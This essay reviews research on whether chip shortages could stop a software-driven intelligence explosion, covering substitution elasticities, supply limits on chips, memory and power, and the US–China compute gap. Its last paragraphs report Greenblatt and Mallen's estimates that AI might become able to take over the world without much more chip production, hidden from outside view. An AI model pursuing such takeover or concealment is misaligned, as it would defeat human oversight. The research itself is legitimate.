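*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly records for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. This gives a company that can substitute computing power for researchers a reason to buy more of it per researcher, and how much more it buys indicates how well one replaces the other.

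The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2.58. When researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, companies use about 2.6 percent more computing power for each researcher. With an elasticity that high, a fixed number of chips puts no ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu then counted only the experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. A researcher may have to test an idea at nearly that scale to find out whether it works there. This frontier version gives an elasticity of −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

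The versions disagree because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power. If they need computing power itself, they were replacing people with something cheaper. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to researchers. If companies need those experiments, they were spending a growing share on something whose relative price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

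Both versions have weaknesses. If the raw computing version were right, the size of a company's largest models should not affect the estimate, but including it lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero. The frontier version depends on a guess about how companies divide their chips. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its development computing power that year for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

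The baseline result also depends on the method, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling on how much adding researchers alone could speed up progress. The ceiling is high, at about 300 times the current pace if researchers and computing power have equal weight.

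The ceiling could stop a software-only intelligence explosion. When the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a fixed team of people would eventually cause one, which they find implausible.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of spending on AI research. If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is exactly 1, a case they considered, and the number of chips is fixed, the returns to research (r, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate) fall to a third of their value. All of the paper's estimates of r then drop below 1.

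The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen give computing power less weight. They guess that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which implies a weight of 40 percent. With that weight, Chan and colleagues' range for r would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.7–1.1, so an explosion would be possible only near the top of the new range.

### Forethought's case for a software-only explosion

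These calculations leave out the effect of better software on experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Davidson makes this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI.

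A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the scale of the largest models matter, and that companies use their efficiency gains to make those models larger. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, as the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. This is good evidence that a fall in large experiments doesn't stop progress, but the fall may still have slowed it, because the number of researchers and smaller experiments grew rapidly over the same period and could have made up for some of the loss.

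The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, points out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. But Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, researchers limited to small experiments would miss some of the gains.

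Sceptics also cite estimates from the rest of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, with equal weights on labour and computing power, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today, however many brilliant AI researchers a company had. Davidson considers any ceiling below ten times implausible, since abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software.

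Davidson also argues that the economic estimates don't apply well to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The manufacturing data behind them also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best rather than its median employee.

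Davidson's own estimate of the elasticity is 0.83 to 1. He argues that the exact value matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula supports this only loosely. With 1,000 times as much labour, research goes 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1. With 100,000 times as much, it goes 20 times as fast at 0.83 and 316 times as fast at 1.

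Long training runs are another obstacle. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. If it did this for every generation, starting from a two-month run, all the later runs together would take one more month. Training time therefore need not stop an explosion. But shortening it this quickly would require a 30-fold gain every generation, and the example doesn't show that companies could achieve that.

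Eth and Davidson estimated r at roughly 1 to 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed number of chips, which leaves an explosion possible but uncertain. Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software gains could match a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year, without more hardware. At the recent pace of about threefold a year, that would take more than ten years.

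### An experiment that could decide it

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the existing estimates inconclusive and propose an experiment in which an AI company gives randomly chosen research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, then compares what they achieve. To save money, the company could replace some of the staff with AI agents. Or it could simply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

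A doubling is probably too small to be informative, as the table shows. The table gives the pace of research when a company adds researchers but no chips, assuming that both inputs matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Managers could probably tell an elasticity of zero from one of 0.5 or 2.58, but they would have to guess to within a few percent to tell 0.5 from 2.58. A tenfold difference between teams would make the answer much clearer.

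Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This would address the main disagreement directly, but only a developer with enough chips for a frontier training run could do it.

### How long the hardware takes

If better software can't make up for a shortage of chips, progress depends on how fast people can make chips and build data centres to run them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and other records to trace a Chinese example. Workers began clearing land in Inner Mongolia in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Two more followed, in May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects another to open in early 2028.

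An unfinished data centre can be useful, unlike half a critical mass of uranium. Huawei could use its first building while it constructed the others. But data centres take so long to build that companies have to bet on future demand. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If total demand grew at that rate and every site took two years to build, companies would already need 11 times today's operating capacity either running or under construction.

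Chipmakers have to make the same bet on future demand, with plants that are harder to equip. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, misjudged demand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's investment didn't exceed its earlier peak until 2025. In March 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to need at least two more years to meet demand, because it first had to build and equip new clean rooms.

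Maruccia explains in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC also has reason to be cautious, because its production lines could sit idle if AI spending collapsed. It turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips, and its new capacity for advanced chips in Japan and Arizona won't be ready until 2027. So part of the delay comes from TSMC's decisions about how much to build.

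Electricity is a further constraint, especially in the United States. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Developers also need permits and grid connections, which Heffernan lists among the things the federal government could speed up. More efficient chips ease the constraint only slowly. The record power capacity of a single site doubles every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven, which implies that computing power per watt doubles about every two years.

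### A shortage that moves

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) and advanced packaging to join them. When manufacturers ease a shortage of one, output rises only until another runs short.

In 2025 memory and packaging were the scarcest components of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of these chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both memory and packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that chip designers who needed more processors could outbid the makers of phones and computers. They couldn't do the same for memory and packaging, because AI chips already used almost all of the supply.

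Packaging became easier to get in 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that TSMC's packaging shortfall would fall from about 20 to 10 percent during the year. But AI chips did not arrive sooner, because memory had become the tighter limit. In November, *AI: TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026) quoted a report that TSMC was considering making advanced memory itself at Nvidia's request.

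Advanced processors also became scarce. The Decoder reports that AI chips will use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in 2026 and could use 86 percent in 2027. If total production stayed constant, that shift would give AI chips 43 percent more wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. Taking all the remaining wafers from phones and computers would add only another 16 percent. Diverting existing production is quick, but once AI chips have used up what can be diverted, growth depends on new plants.

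These shortages overlapped, and none had a clear end. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC still lacked enough capacity for advanced packaging and for its two most advanced kinds of processor. Money hasn't yet been the main limit for the leading developers. Epoch AI found in an August study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the company's growth. But Epoch AI expected capital spending by five of the largest technology companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so these companies depend increasingly on savings and lenders.

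### Sixteen times the computing power, months ahead

In August 2026 the Horinger site had about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts this at 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest sites in China, but the world's largest data centre already had about that much computing power in August 2024, so by this measure Horinger is two years behind.

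Chinese models are much closer to the leaders. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. It also finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Recent events may have widened the gap. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind and suggests that the lag could grow to nine.

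A large advantage in chips gives a lead of only months because the leaders' models improve so quickly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's calculation that this alone would put the United States about 13 months ahead.

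Figures from Cunningham and colleagues give nearly the same answer. Training runs have used four to five times as much computing power each year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. A developer with the same algorithms and a sixteenth of the computing power would therefore be 12 to 13 months behind. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as one newer estimate suggests, the lag would be about nine months. The same advantage in chips gives a shorter lead when progress is faster, as in Kokotajlo's correction about leads. But once AI does the research, a developer with more chips also has more AI researchers and may improve its algorithms faster.

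The actual lag is about half of what chips alone would predict. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and puts the remaining lead at 6.5 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists distillation as one of three ways developers with few chips can keep up, along with copying the leaders' innovations and inventing better algorithms. The Chinese government denies American accusations that its companies have distilled models aggressively, so the size of the effect is disputed.

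DeepSeek's success with few chips is weak evidence that clever researchers can replace computing power, because DeepSeek relied on some experiments the leaders had already run. Followers get some of the benefit of such experiments through published methods and distillation. The evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek were ahead of the leaders.

Rivals use much of the same internet text for early training, but they share much less of the data used in later training. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that later training will use 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. Later training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is at a very early stage. Qian adds that Chinese companies struggle to attract researchers from the United States partly because they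 have too few chips for people to try new ideas.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this can't make up for the chips and memory it lacks. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as China's. A Chinese data centre would therefore have about 40 percent as much computing power as an American one with the same power supply.

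Making more memory would only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should rise from nearly three times to nine. The overall gap would only about halve, because Huawei's bottleneck would begin to shift from memory to the performance of its chips.

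Chinese developers therefore also rent chips abroad. Foreign cloud services provide more than a fifth of China's AI computing power, according to estimates in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has tightened the rules on such rentals, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. Leading American companies have also made distillation harder.

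Anthropic, which would benefit from tighter controls, argues that closing both routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that ending distillation would restore a lead of about 13 months, near the bottom of that range. A longer lead would require a larger gap in chips or in secret methods.

### What machines would have to build

If software can't get around the shortage of chips, AI could help make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps produce more of them. AI can do most chip design on a computer, and a better design gets more computing power from the same wafers. But a factory still has to make the new chip, and it faces the same shortages of memory and packaging.

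To produce many more chips, robots would have to make, install and maintain the machines inside chip plants as well as put up the buildings. They would also need to expand the supply of memory, packaging and electricity. Suppose a plant takes two years, half for construction and half for installing and adjusting machines. If robots did the construction ten times as fast, the plant would still take about 13 months. Robots also need chips and factories, so the first ones would compete for scarce parts before they relieved any shortage.

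China's experience suggests that equipment is a harder problem than construction. China has a large industrial workforce and strong reasons to replace foreign suppliers, but Heffernan writes that a Chinese machine for printing circuits onto chips, announced in 2023, has never gone into use. Heffernan also cites an estimate that only 26 percent of the 7-nanometre chips from China's main manufacturer work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. AI might help engineers solve such problems faster, but they would still need to make and test chips.

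A developer that had to expand chip production would also need help from other companies, such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Greenblatt and Mallen argue that selling AI labour to such firms would show the world how powerful AI had become. Construction would slow the developer down, and governments and suppliers would have more time and influence.

Greenblatt and Mallen estimate that if AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, there is about a 75 percent chance that it could become capable of taking over the world without first increasing chip production more than tenfold. They put the chance that it actually would become capable this way at about 60 percent. These are personal guesses that they expect to revise, but the estimates imply that a chip shortage will probably not force a developer to reveal its progress.
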